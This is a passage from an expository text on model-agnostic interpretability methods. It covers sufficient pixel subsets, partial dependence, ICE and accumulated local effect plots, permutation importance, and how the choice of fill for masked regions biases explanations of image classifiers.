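5. Starting from a fully masked image, reveal pixels in order of responsibility until the original label returns.

Each value in (1 OR 1) has a responsibility of 1, although its leave-one-out score is 0. In (1 AND 1), each has a responsibility of 1/2.

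Chockler and colleagues report explanations that average 3% to 5% of the image. They are so small partly because the original label only has to rank first, which may require very little confidence when there are 1,000 classes. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, ResNet50 labels a photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6, but gives the sufficient set the same label with a confidence of only 0.04. Recovering the original confidence required 82% of that photograph, and an average of about 53% of the image across their tests. Kelly and Chockler therefore let the analyst require the sufficient set to keep a minimum share of the original confidence.

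### Confident predictions from meaningless pixels

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, had already proposed a query-only search for "sufficient input subsets", minimal sets of features that keep the model's confidence above a threshold when everything else is masked. The search starts with the full input. At each step, it masks each remaining pixel in turn and permanently removes the one whose loss lowers the confidence least. The last pixels left are the candidates for the subset.

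This takes about 525,000 queries for a 32 × 32-pixel picture, but would take more than a billion for a 224 × 224-pixel photograph. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, used the original search on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes, and a faster gradient-based version on the larger photographs of ImageNet.

On CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues kept the last 5% of the pixels, about 51 per picture, and set the rest to zero. The classifiers were about as accurate as on full pictures and slightly more confident. Four people who looked at 100 of these pictures identified only 19.2% correctly on average, compared with roughly 94% for people shown full pictures. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a classifier assigns a class with high confidence based on pixels that people find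 meaningless.

On ImageNet, the classifier Inception v3 needed on average 9% of the pixels to be at least 90% confident. These pixels were often outside the object. For a pizza, they followed the edge of the plate and the table behind it, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky.

One interpretation is that the models are at fault because they have learned patterns that predict the benchmark's labels but have little to do with the object. To test this, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the selected pixels. The table gives their accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images.

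| Network | Trained and tested on full pictures | Trained on full pictures, tested on selected 5% | Trained and tested on selected 5% | Trained and tested on random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

The search chose pixels that preserve each network's own prediction, so the second column of results is less surprising than it looks. The third column is stronger evidence, because a new network couldn't learn to classify unseen pictures from pixels that carried no signal. But some of that signal may come from the selection, since the original network's predictions also guided which pixels were kept in the test pictures, and the pattern of kept pixels could reveal those predictions to the new network. Random pixels can't reveal them, and they still gave an accuracy of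 about 50%, five times the rate of guessing.

The other reading is that the test is at fault. A picture that is 95% blank is an off-distribution input, but the classifier must still assign it a class. There are more than 10⁸⁶ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, so the search has many chances to find a combination that happens to activate the network strongly, much as an unrestricted mask does. The subsets also transfer poorly between networks. One ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second, trained the same way from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on them.

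The sufficient set can also depend on the replacement value. Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, found sufficient sets for a photograph of an ibex using several replacement values. The sets differed, and none included any part of the animal. When the researchers instead switched off the corresponding parts of the network, the sufficient set overlapped the ibex.

Both readings are probably partly right. Carter and colleagues showed that these networks confidently label pictures in which people see almost nothing, which is a weakness whatever its cause. This does not establish that the networks depend on those pixels in an ordinary photograph, because pixels can be enough to produce a prediction even if removing them would not destroy it. Hiding the selected pixels and leaving the rest visible would test this. If the prediction stayed the same, the pixels would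 be only one of several sources of evidence.

Carter and colleagues also found that blanking a random fifth of the pixels during training and testing led to larger sufficient subsets. For ResNet20, it raised accuracy on corrupted pictures from 69% to 75% and lowered accuracy on clean ones by 1.5 points. This fits both readings, since such training discourages reliance on a few pixels and makes masked pictures more like the training data.

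### Where the search starts

Because these searches try only a small fraction of the possible masks, their results can depend on where they begin. Fong and Vedaldi start with the smallest blurred circle at the image's centre that removes 99% of the class score. This suits ImageNet, where the main object is often in the middle, but it may favour central regions. In ReX, the first random cut can change the result considerably. The responsibility map for the bus was crude after one cut. Averaging over more cuts revealed a peak on each side of the person, and after 100 cuts the rear tyre clearly dominated.

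A greedy search adds one region at a time, always picking the one that raises the score most. It can miss two regions that matter only together, as in AND, because neither looks useful at the first step. To address this, *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two methods for choosing a starting set using only model queries. TRACE samples random masks with a fixed number of visible regions, keeps the highest-scoring masks, and makes their visible regions more likely to appear in the next round. CoPAIR groups neighbouring regions into larger blocks and tests the blocks singly and in pairs. A greedy search then ranks the remaining regions.

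They divided photographs into 64 regions and measured the average class probability as regions were revealed in the order found. For correctly classified photographs, TRACE raised this average from 0.841 to 0.848 on the classifier ResNet-101, and CoPAIR lowered it slightly to 0.839. On CLIP RN101, a model trained on captioned images, TRACE raised the average from 0.668 to 0.685 and CoPAIR raised it to 0.704. All these searches used fewer queries than the ordinary greedy search.

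Gu and colleagues also removed the regions in the same order, where a lower average is better. TRACE made this average worse on both models, raising it from 0.130 to 0.142 on ResNet-101 and from 0.046 to 0.072 on CLIP RN101. In these experiments, TRACE scored masks only by how well the visible regions preserved the prediction. The better starting point therefore led to regions that came closer to being sufficient for the prediction, but removing them disrupted it less.

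## How can one plot a predictor's effect across a dataset?

A bank that has explained one rejected application may next want to know how income affects its model's output in general. An analyst can plot the output against income by changing income step by step, but must choose how to set the other predictors. Lek's profile method holds them at artificial levels, such as all at their minimum. The most widely used method instead averages the output over the records in the dataset.

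### Partial dependence

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, proposed partial dependence plots to make sense of boosted trees, which are models that add up many small decision trees. The procedure works for any model:

1. Choose a value of the predictor, such as an income of $30,000.
2. Write it into every row of the dataset and leave the other columns alone.
3. Run the model on all the altered rows and average the outputs.
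4. Repeat for other values and join the averages with a line.

For a dataset of n rows, the height of the curve at x is

PD(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(x, other predictors of row i)

This is v(S) under marginal replacement, with only one predictor kept. Computing the curve at 50 values over 10,000 rows takes 500,000 queries. For decision trees, Friedman gives a shortcut that needs no data. It follows both branches wherever the tree splits on another predictor and weights each branch by the share of training rows that went that way.

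The curve describes the predictor's effect completely in two cases. If the model has the form g(x) + h(others), every row responds to x in the same way, and the average is g plus a constant. If it has the form g(x) · h(others), the average is g times a constant. In all other cases the shape of the effect differs between rows, so one curve is only a summary.

An analyst who suspects an interaction can set two predictors at once and plot the prediction as a surface. Friedman did this with data on 13,317 garnets from around the world. His model predicted each garnet's titanium concentration from ten other concentrations and the geological setting of the rock. Gallium and zirconium influenced the prediction most. Their surface showed what two separate curves would have hidden, that the prediction hardly depended on either one when the other was at its lowest, and that raising one amplified the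 effect of the other.

The models' accuracy suggests that the interactions exist in the garnets themselves, not just in this one model. An additive version made errors 57% as large as those of a constant guess, and allowing interactions reduced this to 43%. In Friedman's other dataset, 9,409 questionnaires from shoppers in the San Francisco Bay Area, an additive model predicted income almost as well as more complex models, so the single-variable curves left out little. The curve for age peaked at 45 to 54.

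### Effects that cancel in the average

Suppose f = x₁x₂, where x₂ is equally often +1 and −1, independently of x₁. Whatever value we write into the x₁ column, the positive and negative outputs cancel when averaged, so the partial dependence curve is flat. Yet x₁ affects every row, because the output rises with x₁ where x₂ is +1 and falls where x₂ is −1. Since the model is a product, the curve equals x₁ times a constant by Friedman's rule, but that constant is the average of x₂, which is zero.

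Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) address this problem in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* by drawing one curve per row instead of averaging them. They call the result an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot. Partial dependence is the average of the ICE curves, so computing either one produces the model outputs needed for the other. Friedman had suggested a similar approach in 2001, drawing the curve for a few randomly chosen rows to see how much it varied.

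Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 rows in which the outcome falls by 5 for each unit increase in X₂ when X₃ is negative and rises by 5 otherwise. They fitted boosted trees to the data. The partial dependence curve for X₂ was almost flat, but the ICE curves formed two clear groups, one rising and one falling.

They found a milder case in a well-known dataset of house prices around Boston, using a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The partial dependence of the predicted price on the age of a neighbourhood's homes was nearly flat. The ICE curves started at very different heights, which made them hard to compare, so Goldstein and colleagues shifted them all to start at zero. The shifted curves spread apart, differing by up to about 14% of the range of prices at the right-hand edge. A plot of the slopes showed that the curves changed little below about 60 on the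 dataset's age scale, while above that some rose and others fell. Colouring the curves by number of rooms showed that home size explained much of the difference. Predicted prices rose with age in neighbourhoods of larger homes and fell in neighbourhoods of smaller ones.

ICE plots solve only the averaging problem. As *VINE* (2019), a later visualisation tool, notes, they inherit the other weaknesses of partial dependence.

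### Queries where there are no data

The most serious of these weaknesses appears when predictors are correlated. Setting the floor area to 400 square metres in every row of a housing dataset produces one-room flats of 400 square metres. The model returns a price for these flats, even though its training data contained nothing similar.

Apley (2016) raises this objection in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, whose 2020 journal version added Jingyu Zhu as an author. A flexible model such as a tree can't be expected to give sensible values far from the data, because nothing in the training data constrained it there, though a simple formula of the right form might.

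One could average only over rows whose own floor area is close to 400 square metres. For two predictors, this gives

M(x₁) = E[f(X₁, X₂) | X₁ = x₁]

Apley calls the result a marginal plot, which is confusing because it uses conditional replacement. The plot avoids inputs far from the data but mixes up the effects of different predictors. Homes with a large floor area also have more rooms, so the curve for floor area includes any effect the number of rooms has on the prediction. Friedman had already rejected this kind of average in 2001 because it fails to recover g even when the model is g(x) + h(others). The next section covers the wider dispute over which kind of replacement is right in general.

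### Accumulated local effects

Apley's solution averages changes in the output instead of the output itself. The accumulated local effect (ALE) of x₁ is

ALE(x₁) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x₁ (X₁, X₂) | X₁ = z] dz − constant

where z runs from the lowest value in the data up to x₁. At each z, the formula takes the slope of the model in the x₁ direction, averages it over rows that really have x₁ near z, and adds up the averages along the way. The constant shifts the curve so that its average over the data is zero.

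The estimate needs only queries, so it also works for models without slopes, such as trees:

1. Cut the range of x₁ into K intervals, usually with equal numbers of rows in each.
2. For each row in an interval, run the model twice, with x₁ moved to the upper edge and then to the lower edge, and subtract.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the one that contains the value of interest, and centre the curve.

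As a formula, before centring,

ALE(x) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(zₖ, others of row i) − f(zₖ₋₁, others of row i)]

where the outer sum runs over the intervals up to x, the inner one over the nₖ rows in interval k, and zₖ₋₁ and zₖ are the interval's edges. The subtraction prevents the mixing. For f = x₁ + x₂², each difference is (zₖ + x₂²) − (zₖ₋₁ + x₂²) = zₖ − zₖ₋₁, and x₂ drops out.

This can be worked by hand with four rows. Suppose f = x₁x₂ and x₂ equals x₁ in every row, with values 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, and the range of x₁ is split into two intervals, 0 to 2 and 2 to 4. In the lower interval, moving x₁ from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1 in one row and 3 in the other, an average of 2. In the upper interval, moving x₁ from 2 to 4 raises it by 5 and 7, an average of 6. The uncentred curve is therefore 0, 2 and 8 at x₁ = 0, 2 and 4, which matches x₁²/2 at those points.

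The table compares the three curves when x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal and spread evenly between 0 and 4. The last column is for a different model, f = x₁, which ignores x₂.

| Curve | Effect of x₁ in f = x₁x₂ | At x₁ = 2 | At x₁ = 4 | Effect of x₂ in f = x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 2x₁ | 4 | 8 | None |
| Marginal plot | x₁² | 4 | 16 | Rises as x₂ |
| ALE | x₁²/2 | 2 | 8 | None |

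Only the marginal plot shows an effect of x₂ in a model that doesn't use it. In the product model, the marginal plots also count the same change twice. When both predictors rise together from 0 to 4, the output rises by 16, and the marginal plots show the full rise of 16 for each predictor. ALE splits the rise into 8 for each, which is why a factor of one half appears.

The straight line and the parabola are both correct, but they describe different changes. The straight line, from partial dependence, shows what happens on average when x₁ changes alone and x₂ can take any value in the dataset. The parabola, from ALE, adds up the effects of small changes in x₁ for rows that already have similar values of x₁. Only the straight line depends on outputs such as f(4, 0.5). These are as valid as any others when f is a known formula, but when f is a fitted model they are guesses about a region without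 data.

### Comparisons on fitted models

Apley tested how bad these guesses can be. He scattered 200 points closely around a diagonal line, so x₁ and x₂ were strongly correlated, and computed the outcome as x₁ + x₂². He then fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves. At low values of x₁ the partial dependence curve was much too high, because the tree overestimated the outcome in the empty corner where x₁ is low and x₂ is high. The marginal plots for the two predictors looked almost alike, and each mixed both effects. The ALE curves were close to the true effects, a line for x₁ and a parabola for x₂.

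He repeated the comparison of partial dependence and ALE with a small neural network, adding noise to the outcome and drawing 50 new datasets. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time, but many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. The networks still predicted about as well as the noise allowed, explaining 96.5% to 97.5% of the variance in cross-validation, against a theoretical figure of 97.2%. An accuracy test doesn't detect the errors in the partial dependence curves because the test points lie along the same diagonal as the training points.

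Apley designed these examples to show the problem. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*. They mainly studied whether to compute such curves on training or held-out data. One of their test functions is x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂, with a correlation of 0.9 between x₁ and x₂. They compared each estimated curve with the true curve of the same kind. The table shows the average squared error of the curve for x₁, computed on held-out data.

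| Tuned model | Rows in total | Partial dependence | ALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 1,250 | 0.301 | 0.047 |
| Boosted trees | 10,000 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Smooth curves with pairwise interactions | 1,250 | 0.009 | 0.015 |

For boosted trees, eight times as much data reduced ALE's error by almost 90% but partial dependence's error by only 40%. Partial dependence probably improved less because new data points fall into the same narrow band as the old ones and leave the rest of the space empty. The model in the last row can represent the true function almost exactly, so it extrapolates well, and its partial dependence was slightly more accurate than its ALE. The harm from correlated predictors therefore depends on the model as well as the data.

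ALE and partial dependence plots can be nearly identical, as they were when Apley fitted boosted trees to census records of 30,162 Americans to predict who earned more than $50,000 in 1994. But ALE was much faster to compute, because it queries the model twice per row however many intervals there are, while partial dependence queries it once per row for every value on the axis. On a laptop, an ALE curve took 9 seconds and a partial dependence curve about 9 minutes. For the joint effect of two predictors, ALE took 15 seconds and partial dependence 35 minutes.

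### Where ALE curves mislead

ALE still averages the slopes within each interval, so opposite effects can cancel. For f = x₁x₂ with x₂ equally often +1 and −1 in each interval of x₁, the ALE curve for x₁ is as flat as the partial dependence curve. Okoli (2024), in *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques*, is therefore too generous in listing resilience to interactions among the advantages of ALE.

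When predictors are correlated and interact, it is unclear what a single predictor's curve means. Let x₁ and x₂ be normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. For f = x₁x₂, partial dependence is zero everywhere and the definition of ALE gives ρ(x₁² − 1)/2. (The 2016 preprint leaves out the factor of one half.) For the same model, the ALE curve is a valley if ρ is positive and a hill if it is negative. Apley thinks one might argue that the parabola is more revealing, since if ρ is large, raising x₁ tends to raise the output where x₁ is positive and lower it where x₁ is negative. But he calls the debate largely academic, because with an interaction this strong nobody should interpret the single-predictor curves without the joint plot.

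According to *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024), Grömping argued in 2020 that partial dependence is conceptually sounder than both alternatives. Partial dependence recovers g from a product g(x) · h(others) even when the predictors are correlated, as long as h doesn't average to zero, whereas ALE is guaranteed to do so only when they are independent.

ALE's two-predictor plot is easy to misread because it leaves out the effects that each predictor has by itself. In the census example, the plot for age and working hours falls by 0.5 in log-odds as a 75-year-old's week goes from 35 hours to 80. This looks as if longer hours reduced the chance of a high income, but when the separate effect of hours is added back in, the log-odds rise by about 0.6. The interaction only means that extra hours go with a smaller rise for older people than for younger ones.

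ALE is noisier than partial dependence on small datasets, because each step of an ALE curve uses only the rows in one interval, while partial dependence uses all the rows at every point. Heiß and colleagues show that, with n rows and K intervals, the sampling variance of partial dependence shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and that of ALE roughly in proportion to K/n. With 250 held-out rows and about 100 intervals, each step uses two or three rows. In one of their tests with tuned boosted trees, ALE's sampling variance was about 100 times that of partial dependence, 0.065 against 0.0006. Even so, this corresponds to a typical error of about 0.26 for a predictor whose true effect spans 10 units. If an interval contains no rows, the estimator has nothing to average. They found no noticeable bias from computing the curves on the training data, so they consider this safe and often preferable, because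 there is usually more training data than held-out data.

Okoli's software adds confidence intervals by recomputing the curve on many random resamples of the rows. The axis must be divided into the same intervals each time, because the curves could not be combined otherwise. The resulting confidence intervals show only the uncertainty that comes from the rows. For small datasets, the software can also refit the model on each resample. Okoli considers most datasets with fewer than 2,000 rows small.

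### Curves around one baseline

Much of the computation in these methods comes from running the model on every row. In *Opening Black Box Data Mining Models Using Sensitivity Analysis*, Cortez and Embrechts extend an older approach that avoids this. In the simplest form of that approach, the analyst moves one predictor through six evenly spaced values while holding the others at a baseline, such as their averages. The resulting variable effect characteristic curve requires six model queries, regardless of the dataset's size.

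The curve is an ICE curve for an artificial average record, so it can miss effects that occur at other values of the other predictors. In the example where x₂ is +1 or −1, x₂ averages 0, a value no row has, and the curve for x₁ is flat. Cortez and Embrechts allow any baseline, including a real record or the average of a group such as patients under eighteen.

They also measure importance by the range, variance or average step size of each curve. These measures can give different results. Outputs of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, 1, 0, 1 have the same range and variance, but their average step sizes are 1/3 and 1.

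To test the method, they built data in which x₁ has about 70% of the influence, x₂ has the rest and x₃ has none. Varying one input at a time ranked x₁ first when the model predicted a number, but usually ranked x₂ first when it predicted a class. Varying all three inputs over a full grid corrected most of the rankings. In one case, however, the grid gave x₃ up to 30% of the importance, perhaps because a full grid includes many combinations that are not in the data.

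A full grid soon requires too many queries as the number of inputs grows. For a model that predicts tasters' ratings of 4,898 Portuguese white wines from 11 chemical measurements, six values per measurement would take 6¹¹ queries, or about 363 million. Cortez and Embrechts therefore varied the measurements one at a time, found that sulphates mattered most, and then varied sulphates together with each of the others. The surface for sulphates and alcohol had two separate regions of high predicted quality, one with low sulphates and 11.7% alcohol and one with higher sulphates and 9.4% alcohol. Separate curves for sulphates and alcohol would not have shown which levels go together. A follow-up, *Using sensitivity analysis and visualization techniques to open black box data mining*, increases the number of sensitivity methods to five and adds random forests and decision trees to the models tested.

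### Shuffling a column

A model with 100 predictors has 100 curves, so an analyst needs a way to decide which to look at first. Analysts usually use permutation importance, which is the rise in the model's average error when they shuffle one column. Leo Breiman introduced this permutation test for random forests in 2001, and measured each tree's error on the rows left out of its training. Later versions work with any model.

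Suppose a model predicts perfectly and its error is measured as squared error. Shuffling a predictor replaces its value x with an unrelated value x′. In a linear model where the predictor has coefficient β, the average squared error rises from zero to the average of (βx − βx′)², which is 2β² times the predictor's variance. More generally, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that if the predictors are independent, a predictor's permutation importance is twice its total Sobol index before division by the output's variance.

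Shuffling creates the same unlikely combinations as partial dependence. Borgonovo and colleagues give the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. Hooker and colleagues criticise permutation importance for this reason in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019). They prove that in a least-squares linear model, a predictor's importance is 2β² times its variance whatever the correlations are, so the unlikely combinations do not distort the score. With a flexible model, the score may depend largely on how the model behaves where it had no data.

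They state in their paper's subtitle that variable importance "requires at least one more model". One can retrain the model without the predictor and see how much accuracy it loses, or shuffle the predictor only among rows with similar values of the other predictors. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, report that Hooker and colleagues recommend this restricted shuffling and show that it estimates the same quantity as retraining. Borgonovo and colleagues propose a variant that transforms each predictor to have a bell-shaped distribution, predicts it from the others, shuffles only the prediction errors and converts the result back. In their example with two strongly correlated predictors, the new points stay within the region covered by the real data.

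Restricted shuffling can make two predictors look unimportant because they are correlated with each other. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂ + 0.4x₃, where all three predictors have variance 1, x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.95, and x₃ is independent of both. The restricted scores of x₁ and x₂ are each proportional to β²(1 − ρ²), where β is the predictor's coefficient and ρ is the correlation between the two.

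| Predictor | Coefficient | Unrestricted shuffling, halved | Restricted shuffling, halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0.0975 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0.0975 |
| x₃ | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

With restricted shuffling, x₃ ranks first, although changing it by one unit moves the output less than half as much as changing either of the other two predictors.

Zhu and Apley want a score that avoids both the empty regions and this deflation. The variance of a predictor's ALE curve is a natural candidate and, in a linear model, equals β² times the predictor's variance, whatever the correlations, but it is zero whenever an interaction flattens the curve. Their measure, path ALE, takes the same small differences as an ALE plot but adds them up along many separate paths through the data instead of averaging them first. This gives a collection of curves, and the score is the variance across the whole collection,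 so rising and falling curves don't cancel.

In their experiments, path ALE ranked predictors much as permutation importance and Shapley values did when the model extrapolated well, with a fraction of the computation. When the model extrapolated badly, path ALE agreed better with reasonable definitions of the true importance. They judge the methods against their own list of desirable properties, some of which they acknowledge are debatable. One is that importance should reflect how strongly the model responds to a predictor. That suits someone who wants to understand the model, but for a hospital deciding whether it can stop measuring x₁, the low score from restricted shuffling is more useful, since x₂ carries almost the same information.

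### When the curve can be read causally

People often read an effect plot as a forecast of what would happen if someone changed the predictor in the world. Qingyuan Zhao and Trevor Hastie set out in 2021 when this is justified for partial dependence. As *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* summarises their result, the curve estimates the causal effect of a predictor on the outcome if the other predictors satisfy the back-door criterion. This criterion, from the theory of causal diagrams, has two parts:

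- The predictor of interest does not affect any of the other predictors.
- The other predictors block every path that links the predictor of interest to the outcome through a cause of that predictor, such as a cause that they share.

If the criterion holds, the average outcome after setting a predictor to x equals the expected outcome given x and the other predictors, averaged over the distribution of the others. Partial dependence is the same average with the model's output in place of the expected outcome. For partial dependence to match the average outcome, the model must therefore also be accurate at every combination of predictor values in the average, including those with little or no data.

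Suppose a model predicts heart disease from exercise, age and weight. The model needs age as a predictor because older people may exercise less and have more heart disease. Without age, the curve for exercise would include part of the effect of age. Including weight causes a problem, however, because exercise can reduce weight. The partial dependence curve keeps each person's weight fixed while changing their exercise, so it leaves out any benefit from losing weight.

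*Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus et al., 2023) proves that partial dependence plots show natural direct effects, the effects of changing one predictor while everything else keeps the value it had before the change. The paper's own plots can show the total effect on the model's output, including the part that passes through other predictors, such as weight. To draw them, the analyst needs a structural causal model, a set of equations for how the predictors influence one another, which can be hard to establish in practice.

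Zhu and Apley use the history of scurvy to show how a missing predictor can mislead. A model that predicted scurvy in sailors only from how much citrus they consumed would show the disease falling as citrus consumption rose. But boiled citrus juice did not prevent scurvy, because boiling degrades vitamin C, the nutrient that prevents it. The curve would describe the model correctly, and further queries to the model could not reveal the mistake, because vitamin C was not one of its inputs.

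## What should replace the part that is removed?

Covering part of an input removes what was there and adds something new, and the model responds to both changes. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a dog on a lawn a "dog" score of 0.9, and a grey square over a patch of lawn lowers the score to 0.6. If different grass in the same place leaves the score at 0.9, the lawn was irrelevant and the square caused the whole drop. For any fill that looks natural but lacks the evidence,

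f(intact) − f(grey) = [f(intact) − f(natural fill)] + [f(natural fill) − f(grey)]

The left bracket measures the loss of evidence, and the right bracket measures the effect of the square's strange appearance. An occlusion map shows only their sum. The error from the square's appearance varies across the image because a grey square adds sharp edges to a black coat and almost none to a grey wall. This variation can change the ranking of regions, whereas a constant error would raise every score by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged.

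A strange fill can also raise a score. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that tends to label an image "dog" if it has many random black pixels. Shapley values for a photograph of a dog could then depend heavily on how the classifier handles black pixels, and the user would learn little about the dog from them.

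### What blacked-out patches do to a classifier

Jain, Salman and colleagues measured this effect on 10,000 ImageNet photographs in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022). They use the term missingness bias for errors that a model makes because of the removed regions rather than the visible ones. They divided each photograph into 16 × 16 pixel patches, blacked out more and more of them, and tracked how the labels predicted by ResNet-50, a convolutional network, changed.

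With half the patches removed, the network's labels were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It labelled one partly masked flatworm "crossword puzzle" and another "jigsaw puzzle". These labels describe the mask, since a picture full of black squares does look a bit like a crossword. The labels changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant patches first. By the time a quarter of the image was gone, the new labels were mostly unrelated in meaning to the original ones.

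Other colours did not help much, whether the average colour of the dataset, a random colour for each image, or a random colour for each pixel. Blurring reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. It also leaves some of the evidence in place. Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what many photographs showed after blurring them completely. If a classifier recognises a ladybird by a red blob, blurring the blob would hardly change the output, so the blob would look unimportant.

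The choice of colour also affects the explanation of a given prediction. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on each photograph with eight different colours and compared the lists of top-ranked regions. For the ResNet, the lists for two colours were little more alike than random lists.

In medicine, the bias can push predictions towards a particular diagnosis. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumour". Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changes the label to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. An occlusion map of this scan could mark those irrelevant parts as important to the diagnosis.

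### Fills that match the surroundings

One remedy for a strange-looking fill is to draw it from what could plausibly have been there. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) did this in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* by adapting Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's prediction difference to images. They slid a 10 × 10 pixel window across the image, replaced its contents ten times, averaged the network's probabilities and converted the change into weight of evidence.

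They compared two kinds of replacement. For marginal replacement, they copied the same window from other photographs, so a patch of sky might appear in the middle of a saxophone. For conditional replacement, they generated new contents for the window from the visible pixels around it, within a 14 × 14 pixel square. To do this they used a multivariate normal distribution, a simple statistical model of how nearby pixels vary together.

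The conditional maps concentrated more on the object than the marginal maps, which gave too much importance to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours, as in the saxophone. Zintgraf and colleagues judged this only by eye. The border that guides each fill is also only two pixels wide. The method is slow because a 224-pixel image has 46,225 window positions, and ten fills for each require about 460,000 queries. Explaining one image took 20 minutes for the network AlexNet and 70 minutes for VGG.

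*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) used much stronger image generators. Its method, FIDO, gives each pixel its own probability of staying visible. It samples masks from these probabilities, fills in the hidden pixels, runs the classifier and adjusts the probabilities using the classifier's gradients, so it is not a black-box method. Chang and colleagues mainly searched for the smallest region that preserves the classification when kept visible. Searching for a region whose removal destroys the classification produced more artefacts. They suspect this is because a fill can destroy the classification by raising the probability of any of the 999 other classes.

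They ran the same search with six fills on 50,000 photographs. To score a map, they cropped the photograph to the smallest box around the highlighted pixels, enlarged the crop and classified it again. The score is

log(area of the box as a share of the image) − log(probability of the class in the crop)

with a minimum area of 5%. Lower is better, because it means that a small crop still gets a confident classification. The last column of the table gives the share of boxes that overlapped too little with the object's true box.

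| Fill | Crop score | Boxes that missed the object |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| Blur | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| Random colours | 0.728 | 50.8% |
| Average of nearby visible pixels | 0.543 | 46.7% |
| Weaker generator (a variational autoencoder) | 0.433 | 50.2% |
| Stronger generator (CA-GAN) | −0.021 | 57.0% |

The strongest generator did best on the crop score, beating even the boxes that people had drawn around the objects, which scored 0.392. It did worst at finding the whole object. Chang and colleagues had expected something like this, because a compact region that preserves the prediction need not fill a large box. The crop score is the better evidence because it involves only real pixels and the classifier. Another of their tests used the generator to fill in pixels during the evaluation, which may have favoured maps made with that generator.

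### When the fill restores the evidence

A generator that fills gaps realistically can make a part seem less important than it is, because it may put the part back. If the beak is removed from a picture of a goose, the generator may fill the gap with another beak. Suppose the classifier's "goose" score is 0.9 with a beak and 0.4 without one, and the generator adds a beak in nine samples out of ten. The average score after the replacement is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85. The beak gets an importance score of 0.9 − 0.85 = 0.05, although the classifier's score is 0.5 lower without a beak.

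One of Chang and colleagues' own tests can't distinguish this fault from success. They masked random pixels in 1,000 photographs, filled the gaps and recorded the probability of the original class. The probability was highest with the two generators, and they treat this as evidence for the generators because removing random pixels shouldn't remove the object. That is reasonable for scattered gaps. But the probability can stay high either because the fill looks natural or because the generator has redrawn what the mask hid, and only the first is desirable for an explanation.

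In a search for a sufficient region, the same problem makes regions look too small. If the visible pixels include a goose's head, the generator may add a matching neck and feathers, so the classifier's input contains more of the goose than the highlighted region does. Cropping the region, as Chang and colleagues did, is a useful check because it doesn't use the generator.

Zintgraf and colleagues accept part of this effect as a property of their method. Under conditional replacement, a pixel gets a high score only if it matters to the classification and is hard to predict from its neighbours. They expect better generators to lower the scores of predictable pixels even further. The beak's score therefore measures how much the beak adds to the rest of the picture, rather than how strongly the classifier responds to beaks, and the beak adds little if the rest already suggests a goose.

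Someone who knows what the evidence looks like can choose a natural fill that lacks it, as Liu and colleagues did when they covered lesions with normal tissue. For an unfamiliar model and an ordinary photograph, nobody knows in advance what the evidence looks like. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations can be only as good as the generator that produces the fill, and Chanchal and colleagues object that a generator adds a second black box to the one that needs explaining.

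### Removing a patch inside the model

Some networks don't need a fill. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and adds a code for the patch's position. The later layers can process any number of tokens. To remove a patch, Jain and colleagues delete its token after the position code is added, so the remaining tokens keep their positions. If a region doesn't line up with the patches, they delete the token of every patch it touches, which removes slightly more of the image than intended.

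ViT-S, a transformer similar in size to ResNet-50, kept its original label even when large parts of the image were removed. When the label changed, the new one was usually related, such as "sea slug" for an image of a flatworm. The model's predictions were not concentrated in a few classes.

Part of the improvement comes from the transformer itself, because ViT-S was also less biased than the ResNet when both were tested with black patches. Dropping the tokens reduced the bias further. Black patches are still risky for transformers, since the model that missed the visible brain tumour was a transformer.

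A photograph with half its tokens missing may also be an off-distribution input. Jain and colleagues trained another ViT-S with half the patches missing at random, and it responded to missing patches much like the original, which suggests that the original already handled gaps well. Deleting tokens requires access to the model's internals, so the technique can't be used on a model behind a web interface.

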